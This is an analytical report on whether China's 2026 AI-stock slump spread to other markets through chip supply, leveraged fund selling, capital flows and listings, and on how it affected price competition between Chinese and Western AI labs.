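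Suppose, using invented figures, that CXMT's new factories add 5% to the world's memory supply, and that buyers take 0.5% more memory for every 1% fall in price. The price would have to fall by about 10% for buyers to take all the extra supply. A Korean maker that sold a chip for $10 and spent $4 on making it would now get $9. Its profit per chip would fall by 17%, from $6 to $5.

CXMT could have this effect before it wins customers abroad. If Chinese phone makers switch to CXMT, Samsung and SK Hynix will have to sell their leftover memory elsewhere, perhaps at a lower price.

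In the summer of 2026, however, memory was scarce, as SK Hynix's shift towards ordinary memory and Samsung's profit forecast had shown. In a shortage, new chips go first to customers who could not get enough, so prices may stay high for some time. New factories also take years to build. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make than ordinary DRAM, so it would probably come under pressure later.

Korean investors had reason to worry about CXMT, but what they feared was future competition. Some investors expected a price war among Chinese chipmakers, which could affect Korea and the United States by lowering memory prices.

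China's slump could help the Korean and American memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The fall in CXMT's shares makes it more expensive to raise money for its next factories. If CXMT expands more slowly, world memory supply will grow more slowly, and prices will be higher than they would otherwise have been. The slump would hurt the three companies only if it also reduced Chinese purchases of phones, computers and servers by enough to outweigh that benefit.

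## Did investors carry losses from China to other markets?

Losses can spread from one country's stock market to another's without any change in trade. An investor who owns shares in Shanghai and New York may lose money in Shanghai and sell shares in New York within days.

Many funds had to sell AI shares in July, October and November 2026, but their heaviest reported selling was in Korean, Taiwanese and American shares. Foreigners owned only about 3% of mainland Chinese shares, so few funds outside China could have lost enough there to cause much selling elsewhere.

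### How a loss in one market becomes a sale in another

Losses spread fastest through investors who have borrowed to buy shares. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $200 million and buys $300 million of shares, including $30 million in Chinese AI companies. The Chinese shares fall 40%, costing the fund $12 million. It now has $288 million of shares and $88 million of its own money. To return to three dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it must sell $24 million of shares.

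The fund can choose what to sell. Managers often prefer shares that are easy to trade and haven't collapsed, such as Nvidia's. A $12 million loss in China would then cause $24 million of sales in New York. The general rule is:

forced sales = (leverage − 1) × loss

Leverage here is the value of the shares a fund holds divided by the fund's own money. A fund that borrows nothing has a leverage of 1, so the formula gives forced sales of zero.

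Lenders can make matters worse by demanding more collateral, which traders call a margin call. If the lender in the example now allows leverage of only 2.5, the fund can keep just $220 million of shares and must sell $68 million. Those sales lower the shares' price, so some other funds that own them may face margin calls too.

Funds without debt have to sell when their savers withdraw money. A fund that follows an Asian index then sells some of its shares in every country, so savers frightened by losses in China can cause sales of South Korean shares. But falling Chinese prices alone don't force such a fund to trade, because China's weight in the fund shrinks along with its weight in the index.

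### How much of China's market do foreigners own?

Losses can spread by these routes only through investors who own both Chinese and foreign shares, and the mainland has relatively few of them. Capital controls keep most small investors' savings at home. Residents can normally convert only $50,000 worth of yuan into foreign currency each year, and may not use that money to buy foreign shares directly. They can invest abroad through approved funds and buy some Hong Kong shares through Stock Connect. A small mainland investor who gets a margin call will therefore usually sell other mainland shares.

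Foreign investors held 2.577 trillion yuan ($387 billion) of A-shares through Stock Connect at the end of September, according to 金融界's *北向资金最新A股持仓大换血！银行被加仓至第3大重仓！（附明细）* (2026). Others buy under a separate licence for foreign institutions. 证券时报's *外资机构看好A股 三季度持仓市值增近八成* (2026) found that 49 of these institutions together held more than 270 billion yuan ($40 billion), counting only stakes among a company's ten largest.

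That totals at least 2.85 trillion yuan ($430 billion). The total value of mainland shares passed 100 trillion yuan in August 2025. If they were still worth about that much, foreigners owned roughly 3% of them.

Foreigners own far more of the Chinese companies that trade in Hong Kong and New York, such as Alibaba, than of those that trade on the mainland. A crash in the Hong Kong and New York shares would spread more easily to other markets, but the worst losses of 2026 were on the mainland.

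### What did foreign investors sell?

The value of foreign holdings through Stock Connect fell by 550 billion yuan in the third quarter. Net sales accounted for only 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) of this, according to 中财网. The other 460 billion yuan ($69 billion) came mainly from falling prices, so foreign investors lost far more on the shares they kept than they withdrew from the market. Their net sales still reversed more than half of the second quarter's inflow, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value*.

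Foreign investors sold technology shares and bought bank shares. Cailian Press reported that their holdings in electronics and in power equipment each shrank by more than 200 billion yuan, while their bank holdings grew. Part of the money that left AI shares therefore stayed on the mainland.

Some of the money that left mainland Chinese shares may have gone only as far as Hong Kong. Long-term foreign investors took 86.9 billion yuan ($13 billion) out of mainland shares in the quarter and put HK$86.1 billion ($11 billion) into Hong Kong shares, though the figures don't show whether these were the same investors. Other foreigners sold so heavily in Hong Kong that the market had a small net outflow.

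HSBC found that Asia funds had sold Chinese shares for three months but were still overweight in China, The Straits Times reported. This means China made up a larger share of their holdings than of their benchmark indexes, so they stood to lose more than those indexes if the slump continued.

The Stock Connect figures stop at the end of September, so they miss the second slide in November.

### How large were these flows?

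The table puts the sums side by side.

| Amount | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Record one-day foreign withdrawal from Taiwanese shares, mid-October | $9.3 billion |
| Net foreign sales through Stock Connect, third quarter | $13.5 billion |
| Estimated price losses on foreigners' Stock Connect holdings, third quarter | $69 billion |
| Fall in the value of Chinese AI shares to late October | $480 billion |
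| Fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November | $2.3–2.5 trillion |

Foreign investors' net share sales equalled about 3% of the $480 billion loss. The Nasdaq 100 lost about five times that $480 billion in a single day.

The 3% does not measure how much of the slump foreigners caused, because a sale at a lower price reduces the value of every share in the company, including those that nobody sold. If each dollar of selling cut the market's value by, for illustration, five dollars, foreign sales would account for $68 billion, or 14% of the loss. The outflow and the loss also cover different companies and periods. The outflow includes every industry and ends in September, and purchases of bank shares offset some of the selling of chip shares.

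A small loss can set off a bigger one if investors have borrowed heavily, so China's loss could have done harm even though America's was larger. The leverage formula gives a rough idea of how much selling China's loss could have caused. If a tenth of foreigners' $69 billion in losses had fallen on funds with a leverage of 3, those funds would have had to sell about $14 billion of shares. The Nasdaq 100 was worth roughly $39 trillion before 5 November, so even if all the selling had hit that index, it would have amounted to less than 0.04% of its value. With the same fivefold effect on prices, the index would have fallen by about 0.2%.

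Forced selling could have done more damage in a smaller market, or in a few shares that many funds owned.

### Which losses forced hedge funds to sell?

Banks' prime brokerage units lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, so they can see what their clients are selling. In Goldman Sachs's data, the three main types of hedge fund did not all lose more than 0.8% on the same day at any time between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. In 2026 they did so on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026). The February losses came almost five months before the STAR50 peaked.

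If investors carried losses from China to other markets, they most likely did so in July. Zhen (2026), in *Asia stock-picking hedge funds set for record monthly loss, Goldman says*, reported that these funds were heading for their worst month on record. They had lost 18.6% by 28 July and had cut their positions for eight trading days in a row. The STAR50 had been falling all month, so funds that held Chinese shares had losses to cover.

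The popular holdings Goldman named were South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, according to 金融界. 李 reports in *7月“血洗”后，对AI的信仰还在！高盛：对冲基金重押大科技，亚马逊连续11季最受宠* that Goldman traced July's selling among hedge funds worldwide to weak chip shares and the results of the largest cloud companies. In August, nine of the funds' ten favourite shares were still tied to AI, and Chinese losses had not driven them out of American AI companies.

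Heavy selling began on October 8, two days after the Nasdaq's record. Hedge funds sold a Goldman basket of about 100 AI-related shares for five straight sessions and moved money into healthcare and everyday consumer goods, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash tech exposure at fastest pace in a decade* reported that by the following week, they had cut their technology holdings at the fastest pace in at least a decade.

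The worst day was 15 October, when the KOSPI fell about 8% after high American inflation figures raised expectations of further interest-rate rises. Goldman's data for Asia that day showed hedge funds selling mainly Korean and Taiwanese shares, and most of those sales closed bets on AI, according to 许 (2026), *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌”，量化基金遭遇8月以来最惨一日*. Foreigners pulled about $9.3 billion out of Taiwan in one day that week, more than two-thirds of what they had taken out of China through Stock Connect in a quarter.

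Funds still had plenty of borrowed money at risk. Goldman's clients held positions worth 310% of their own capital, counting both shares they owned and bets against other shares. Bruno Schneller, who invests in hedge funds at Erlen Capital Management, saw the episode as a rush out of a crowded trade rather than a rejection of AI.

Chinese shares added to the funds' losses. China-focused stock pickers lost 11% in October and Asia-focused equity funds lost 9.4%, according to Hedgeweek's *Asia hedge funds hit by AI selloff*. Some managers probably sold Korean or Taiwanese shares partly to cover losses in China. Goldman's figures don't show how many did, because they cover which shares a fund sold but not which loss led it to sell.

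On 6 November, rich investors in Hong Kong and Taiwan faced margin calls, and the KOSPI fell as much as 8.8%. Some of those investors may have owned Chinese AI shares, but the margin calls followed the previous day's crash in New York.

### Did savers withdraw from whole regions?

Investors pulled money out of some Asian funds, though the sums were small. Hong Kong exchange-traded funds that invest in shares had net outflows of HK$14.7 billion ($1.9 billion) in the third quarter, 60% more than in the second, according to Morningstar figures in 智通财经's *晨星报告：香港ETF市场第三季录得83亿港元净流出 总资产下跌至6477亿港元* (2026).

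Investors withdrew HK$8.3 billion ($1.1 billion) from one of these funds, the iShares fund for Asia excluding Japan. It holds Chinese, Taiwanese, Korean and Indian shares, so it had to sell in all four markets to pay them, even if they were worried only about China. Withdrawals can spread a fall from one market to others in this way, but these investors may equally have been worried about Korea, where shares had fallen just as far.

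Global index funds have limited exposure to mainland Chinese shares. MSCI, whose emerging-markets index many funds follow, decided in 2019 to count eligible A-shares at a fifth of their investable value. The STAR50's losses therefore had much less effect on that index than a similar fall in Taiwan or Korea would have had, because shares there count in full.

Investors did not leave the world's stock markets in general either. Hedge funds cut their shareholdings for a fifth week in late November, but longer-term investors kept buying, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity exposure for fifth week as inflows hit $150bn*.

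### Did money leave China for AI shares elsewhere?

China's slump could also have helped foreign AI shares if investors sold in Shanghai and bought in Seoul or New York. The Nasdaq rose while the STAR50 fell in August and September, which fits this idea.

Money leaving China probably did not go to South Korea. Hedge funds had sold more there in 2026 than in any other Asian market, according to Goldman. Around the start of October, foreigners withdrew money from Korea and Japan in the same week that they probably took a small sum out of mainland China, according to 智通财经's *国信证券：9月以来外资流出港股互联网规模靠前* (2026). A general retreat from Asian shares explains that week better than a switch from China to Korea.

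Some of the money that left through Stock Connect may have reached America, but it could not have raised prices there much. The entire outflow in the third quarter equalled about 0.03% of the Nasdaq 100's value.

Chinese savers had little opportunity to move their money into foreign shares themselves. Businesses and individuals in China had a net inflow of $40.7 billion from abroad in September, 35% less than in August, according to Xinhua's *China's cross-border capital inflows ease to 40.7 bln USD in September* (2026). Most of the inflow came from trade in goods. Export earnings this large could offset some money leaving for foreign shares, but probably not a general flight of capital.

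### Did stalled Chinese listings affect Anthropic's?

Losses may also spread through new share sales. After a crash, investors may refuse to pay much for newly listed companies in the same industry, even in other countries.

Chinese companies had raised $37 billion in domestic listings by mid-October, already the highest yearly total in three years, and technology companies accounted for more than a third of it. Hong Hao's forecast that the slump would stop many listings therefore applied to companies still waiting to sell shares. Chinese AI companies prefer selling shares to borrowing, partly because interest rates abroad are high, so those unable to list would be left with worse ways to raise money.

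Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, still went ahead with its listing. It published its plans on 26 October, when the STAR50 had already fallen by about 40%, and sold shares at $83 each in November. The shares later fell below that price but were back above it by 27 November, according to *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high*.

Conditions in the American market are enough to explain this path. The Nasdaq 100 had come close to a bear market, and Anthropic's shares recovered as other American AI shares did. China's slump may have made some buyers more careful about the price, particularly those who compared Anthropic with the Hong Kong-listed labs Zhipu and MiniMax, but there is no direct evidence that the slump lowered the $83 price.

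Competition for investors' money did little to link the markets either. Mainland savers buy most of the shares in mainland listings, and few of them could have bought shares in Anthropic. If Chinese companies postponed their listings, foreign investors would have had slightly more money left for American ones. But Meta alone planned to raise $97.5 billion, more than two and a half times what all of China's domestic listings had raised.

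Very large listings can also unsettle markets through index funds. When a giant company joins an index, funds that track the index must buy its shares, and they pay for them by selling a little of each of their other holdings. The European Central Bank (ECB) covered the risks of large listings and index investing in a special feature of its *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026).

### What did central banks and the IMF expect?

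The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned on 28 June that losses from an AI bust could spread and damage economic growth and lending, according to The Business Times' *AI bust risks ripple effects from growth to credit, BIS says* (2026). China's slump began two days later, after the STAR50 peaked.

In October the IMF said an AI slump could spread to markets worldwide through financial ties between companies and through investors' holdings, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026).

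The ties between companies include circular financing, in which one AI company funds another that promises to buy its products. If the customer gets into trouble, its backer loses both expected sales and the value of its investment. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) described 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in share purchases and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. A crash in Shanghai would spread through these deals only if it hurt one of the companies involved.

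The risk from investors' holdings depends on how many investors would have to sell at once. Vamvakidis and Wu warned that pension funds and insurers increasingly use the same asset managers, which makes simultaneous sales more likely.

The ECB saw much of the danger in America, where it warned of "extreme market concentration" in technology and AI companies, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). Disappointing news about AI could spread losses to other countries and other assets. European banks have little direct exposure, but they have close ties to investment funds and other financial companies that could lose heavily. Officials at the US Federal Reserve also raised AI as a financial stability risk, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

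By 7 December the BIS was less worried. It called the worldwide sell-off since October a "healthy development" and saw no sign of disorderly selling, Cailian Press reported. Investors were looking more closely at individual companies' cash flow and debts.

Prices for insurance against default support that view. Between 1 June and 21 October, the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of debt rose by about $36,000 for a typical hyperscaler and $64,000 for other AI companies, mostly chipmakers. It barely changed for technology companies outside AI. China's slump covered most of that period, but lenders had become more worried about AI borrowers, not about companies in general.

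## Did the fall change competition between Chinese and Western AI companies?

Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers, so the fall in China's AI stocks could hurt or help Western AI companies even if it didn't affect American share prices.

By early December 2026 there was little sign that the slump had changed competition between Chinese and Western AI companies. Large price cuts in China began before the slump, and OpenAI was cutting its own prices. The worst day for a Chinese lab's shares came after another Chinese lab's success.

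### How a lab earns money from a free model

Businesses usually connect to an AI model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model over the internet. They pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Only the maker of a closed model and approved cloud companies can sell access to it, so the price can include a margin to pay for research.

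The Chinese approach that Schwartz described, giving the model away and charging for computing power, exposes a company to competition from anyone with enough chips to sell the same service. In early October, 26 companies were selling access to Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A company called Relace charged $0.65 and $13 for a compressed version.

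Relace did not have to pay for K3's training. As a hypothetical example, suppose processing a batch of work costs $10, and the lab needs another $5 per batch to recover its research costs. Another host can charge $11 and make a profit. If the lab matches that price, it has only $1 per batch to put toward its research costs.

### What the models cost

On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model than K3 at two-thirds of the price and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The table compares it with other models. OpenAI's November prices come from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The last column gives the cost of a job with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

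| Model and seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | $8 | $40 | $64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | $4 | $20 | $32 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | $3 | $15 | $24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI | $2 | $10 | $16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | $2 | $10 | $16 |
| Kimi K3, Relace | $0.65 | $13 | $15 |

K3.1 Pro put pressure on the most expensive American models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its general index, behind Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 53. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 for input and $50 for output in early September, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026). That was five times the price of K3.1 Pro.

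A Western lab can also lose revenue without losing a customer, if the customer gives some of its work to a Chinese lab. The delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for easier ones, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026).

A lower token price doesn't always mean a lower cost per task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens of output in the index tests, against a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At $10 per million, that is $1,500 of output instead of $870. Even so, it cost an average of $2.11 per task, while Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, according to 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. In July, the older K3 cost more to run on office work than Anthropic's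 Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

Moonshot's discount has also shrunk. In November 2025 it charged $2.50 per million output tokens for Kimi K2 Thinking, a sixth of the $15 Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). A year later Moonshot's best model cost four times as much as K2 Thinking had, about the same as Anthropic's current Sonnet. DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi still charged less.

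### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that the slump will help Western labs. If Chinese labs can't raise money, they will train fewer models, and Western labs will be able to charge more.

Open weights would delay this effect. If Moonshot closed, other companies could keep selling K3. Western labs would gain only as the existing Chinese models became outdated and nobody replaced them.

The other prediction is that struggling Chinese labs cut prices to survive, and Western labs lose revenue. A lab that has already paid for its chips gains from any sale that covers electricity and other running costs, even if nothing is left for research. But a lab short of cash can't sell below its running costs for long unless investors fund the losses, and a slump makes such investors harder to find.

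Both predictions could come true, with price cuts in the first year and fewer competitors afterwards. Huxiu's *智谱股价单日暴跌28.5% 市值蒸发超2000亿港元* (2026) reported an industry forecast that at most ten companies making general-purpose models would survive in 2027.

### 17 July: one lab's success hurts its rivals

On 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 28.49% to HK$1,107 in Hong Kong, and MiniMax's fell 15.62% to HK$216. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) attributed the losses to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. Taboga's larger figures cover two days of trading.

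K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were both aimed at companies that want AI to carry out long programming projects. 张 (2026) pointed out in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* that these companies could now run a stronger model on their own machines instead of paying for Zhipu's API. Investors also saw how quickly a technical lead could disappear. Zhipu's shares fell another 19.56% on the next trading day, taking the two-day loss to more than HK$300 billion ($38 billion).

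K3 was probably not the only cause, since technology shares were falling across the market. Huxiu also cited worries about DeepSeek's growing funds and Zhipu's strategy. Zhipu had told staff that it would not seek quick income from AI applications for two years, but told buyers of its new shares that some of their money would fund commercial expansion. It had also raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter because computing power was scarce, and lost some customers to cheaper rivals.

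Competition therefore lowered share prices that day. The slump would have changed competition only if lower share prices had affected what the labs charged or released.

### Did the Chinese labs run short of money?

By the end of June, Zhipu had spent HK$4.59 billion of the HK$4.90 billion from its January listing. On 13 July it completed a sale of new shares at HK$1,588 each, which raised another HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion). Four days later the shares were worth 30% less.

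The company expects that money to last until the end of 2027, so the slump did not force it to stop research in 2026. By 20 October the share price was below HK$500, down 83% from its peak of HK$2,980, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型股持续走低，智谱跌6%，MINIMAX跌7%* (2026). The next sale of shares will be harder, because raising the same sum at that price would take more than three times as many new shares.

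MiniMax was in a weaker position than Zhipu. It was seeking $2 billion after its shares had fallen 80% (Jiang, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*). That was about a fifth of its market value after the fall of 17 July. Zhipu had raised twice as much by increasing its number of shares by only about 4%.

Moonshot and DeepSeek had no listed shares to lose value. Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in cash in July and was still raising money, according to Huxiu. DeepSeek had just raised 51 billion yuan ($7.7 billion) in its first round of outside funding. It was preparing another round and planned to list on the stock market in 2027. The slump threatens the listing more than the new funding round.

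Moonshot's immediate problem was a shortage of chips. It stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it lacked computing power, according to Caixin's *Kimi新发模型K3暂停新用户订阅 其他大模型公司股价下挫* (2026). More money helps only if the company can find chips to buy or rent.

Alibaba was the least exposed of the five, because its other businesses can pay for its Qwen models.

These labs had most of their known funding by mid-July, only two weeks into the slump. They could keep working because of these reserves, but money raised by July doesn't prove that investors were still willing to fund them in October. The Straits Times reported that frustrated investors had moved into safer shares and that technology companies would probably raise money more slowly as a result.

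Chinese labs kept releasing new models, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro in October. K3.1 Pro was available as an open-weight model by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Labs plan and pay for training months ahead, so a shortage of money in the autumn of 2026 might not affect releases until 2027.

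### Did they cut prices to survive?

Some of the deepest price cuts came before the slump, while the STAR50 was still rising. Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99% in May, and Tencent's cloud business cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5% in June, according to Zhou's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

DeepSeek's low prices were also profitable. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business aimed to earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months. If equipment lasts five years, or 60 months, it brings in six times what it cost:

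gross margin = 1 − 1 ÷ 6 = 83.3%

DeepSeek's actual margin in the first seven months of 2026 was 82.9%, according to a report by The Information that Zhou cited. A company with that margin could halve its prices and still keep about 66% of the lower revenue after running costs. The margin excludes research and salary costs, so DeepSeek as a whole may earn much less or lose money.

In August DeepSeek began charging half as much outside busy hours, which helps it sell computing power that would otherwise sit idle. It cut prices again in September with V4.1 Flash, which needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory to keep track of a conversation. Lower costs explain these cuts, which came during the slump, better than a shortage of money does.

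Moonshot's cut in October looks more like a response to pressure. K3 is expensive to run. Zhou took one distributor's test of an eight-chip Nvidia server and estimated the cost from rental prices:

- The server handled about 4.05 million tokens of input and the same amount of output in an hour.
- Renting eight chips at $8.99 each cost $71.92 an hour.
- A million tokens of each therefore cost about $17.80.

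Moonshot charged $18 for that amount of work with K3. It charges $12 with K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 that probably costs about as much to run. Moonshot's real costs must differ from this estimate, and Relace's price of less than $14 suggests that an efficient host's costs can be lower. Even so, Moonshot probably has much less room to cut prices than DeepSeek.

Moonshot's new price was exactly what OpenAI already charged for GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Zhou, most Chinese labs set prices by looking at rival models, so Moonshot was probably matching an American competitor. If so, American pricing was putting pressure on Chinese prices.

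Moonshot is also withdrawing its older K2.6 and K2.7 Code models from its API. New customers lost access on 31 October, and existing ones will lose it around the end of December, according to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models*. This suggests that Moonshot isn't desperate for sales, since a lab that was would be more likely to keep offering its older models.

### What happened to Western prices?

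OpenAI's prices fell, but they should have risen or at least stopped falling if the slump had given Western labs more power over prices. On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, half the price of the previous Sol. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 and $0.50. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that OpenAI attributed the lower prices to finding cheaper ways to run models and reuse earlier work.

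In November OpenAI cut the price of its most expensive model by 20% when GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra. The price of Sol stayed the same, but the new version needs fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI did not mention Chinese rivals when it explained the September price cuts. Competition could still have mattered, because a company without strong rivals could have kept more of the savings from lower costs as profit. OpenAI cut prices most for its cheaper models, where Chinese labs compete hardest, which is consistent with competitive pressure. But OpenAI's rivals also include Anthropic and Google, so the pattern doesn't show how much of that pressure came from Chinese labs.

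A price cut reduces revenue unless customers buy enough extra to make up for it. After a 50% cut, a lab needs to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same amount. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, but none of the reports named Chinese labs as a cause.

Either way, the slump can't explain much of the competition, because Chinese labs were already putting pressure on Western prices in May and June, when China's AI shares were rising sharply.

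### The DeepSeek shock and its sequel

The best-known case of Chinese AI moving American shares followed a Chinese success. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17% of its value after DeepSeek released R1, a model that challenged assumptions about America's lead in AI. Investors reasoned that if labs could build good models with less computing power, they might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

American technology shares soon recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth many billions of dollars, according to InternetUA. Nvidia needed a gain of about 20% to make up its loss. It gained far more, and by 2026 it was the world's most valuable company.

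Kimi K3 caused a similar scare in July 2026. Share indexes in South Korea and Taiwan fell more than 6% on 17 July and Japan's fell 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). In New York the Nasdaq lost 1.4% and Nvidia 2.21%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). K3 probably caused only part of these losses.

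OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, but Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, said K3 had cut estimates of their combined value by $314 billion. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) also reported that shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose as much as 5.4% on the following Monday. Investors expected competition among labs to increase spending on chips.

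These cases suggest that China's slump should have helped American labs, if it affected them at all. If investors sell shares in OpenAI's backers because a Chinese lab has become stronger, they have some reason to buy those shares when Chinese labs weaken. This reasoning fails if the Chinese shares fell because AI in general looked less profitable, since that would be bad for labs in both countries.

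### Do cheap Chinese models make an American bubble more likely?

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argued in November 2025 that cheap Chinese models increased the risk of an AI bubble in the United States. American share prices were based on the expectation that expensive models would eventually earn enough to pay for huge investments, but American companies were already choosing Chinese alternatives. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had moved much of one company's work to Kimi K2. By one estimate, K2 had cost just $4.6 million to train.

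The argument doesn't depend on a crash in China. A crash that left Chinese labs short of money would weaken it, because American labs would then face less competition on price.

One reply is that cheaper AI increases demand for chips. In the investment newsletter column *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, Lango (2026) pointed out that K3 frightened chip investors and then faced a chip shortage itself. If a new model needs half as much computing power for each task but customers give it three times as many tasks, total demand for computing power rises by 50%. This is a better defence of Nvidia than of OpenAI, since a chipmaker can profit from the extra work whichever lab does it.

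Another reply is that Chinese models may not stay both cheap and competitive. K3.1 Pro costs as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, and by December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes. The gap was three points in October. Changes to the index may account for some of the increase, since K3's score dropped from 57 in July to 44 in October. But if the gap is real, customers with the hardest tasks still have a reason to pay Western prices.

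Chatham House considered the opposite case a month later, in *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). If an American bubble burst, American labs might shrink, raise their prices and rely more on military contracts. Chinese labs could then use cheaper open models to win customers in poorer countries. State funding would protect the Chinese labs from some of the financial damage.

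By the same reasoning, a crash in China would give Western labs a chance to win customers. In 2026 that chance was small, because the leading Chinese labs kept releasing models and anyone could still download their earlier open ones.

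## Was China's fall an early sign of trouble elsewhere?

A fall in one market can be an early sign of trouble in another without causing it. If investors everywhere begin to doubt that AI will be profitable, the most expensive shares may fall first, because their prices depend most on profits many years away. Cheaper shares follow if the doubts grow.

American AI shares fell in October and November 2026, partly over such doubts. But they fell much less than Chinese ones, and they had been far cheaper relative to profits. China's slump was a reasonable warning that AI shares could fall sharply, but it gave little indication of when American ones would fall or how far.

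### The case for a warning

The Nasdaq was 6% below its record when Reuters called China's slump an "ill omen" in an analysis carried by The Straits Times. Ten days later the index was almost 12% below its record, and on 4 December it was still at least 9% below.

The reasons for the two falls overlapped. D'Silva saw the Chinese crash as a glimpse of what happens when excitement about AI meets "cold financial math". By one estimate, the industry needs about $600 billion of revenue a year to earn an adequate return on its hardware. Customers were expected to spend only $64 billion on generative AI in 2026. That forecast looks too low, since OpenAI alone was earning about $50 billion a year by the end of November, but even if customers spent three times as much as expected, the gap would exceed $400 billion.

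People were discussing a possible AI bust before the Nasdaq peaked in October. Chatham House's *Is the AI boom about to bust?* (2026), a podcast released on 7 August, described AI as a money pit for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its panel considered whether a crash could also bring down overinvested economies.

China's AI shares also began to fall while the companies' results were improving. *‘Big Short’ 2.0?* (Wu, 2026) reports that their earnings momentum was improving at the start of July. Good results therefore don't protect an overpriced share from falling, which is a worrying precedent for companies such as Nvidia.

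The timing is weaker evidence. South Korean chip shares plunged before the STAR50 peaked, so an early sign could have come from Seoul instead. Chinese officials worried about trouble spreading into China from abroad. On 27 November the State Council called for better protection against "imported risks", according to Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026).

### Two Chinese hedge funds' letters

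Two well-known Chinese hedge funds had warned of a bubble in the last days of the rally. Both thought the danger was global.

Wealspring, which manages more than $1.4 billion, told its investors on 23 June that it expected many popular mainland shares to lose 80–90% of their value or more, and feared the collapse was not far off, according to 金融界. Its founder, Yang Dong, is famous in China for warning of the market's peak in 2007.

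Wealspring argued that most companies building AI infrastructure were ordinary manufacturers with little lasting protection from competitors and a constant need for new investment. A surge in demand had made them very profitable. Wealspring compared this to solar power a few years earlier, when shortages of solar glass and silicon produced huge profits and large advance orders until new factories ended the shortages. It added that AI shares could crash before demand slowed or supply grew, because their prices had risen too far.

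To support the global claim, Wealspring compared the total value of each country's shares with its yearly economic output. The American ratio, which had reached about 180% at the height of the dot-com bubble, was now above 240%, and the ratios in South Korea and Japan were around 200%. This measure is crude because large American companies earn much of their profit abroad, which raises the ratio even if their shares are reasonably priced.

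Two days before Wealspring wrote, Banxia, run by Li Bei, had argued that the trigger for the bubble's collapse had already appeared, because Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed markedly. Li expected Anthropic's revenue to be well below the market's optimistic forecasts by the end of the year, which would lead investors to lower their forecasts of AI spending, according to 东方财富网's *旗下产品单周大跌15%？* (2026).

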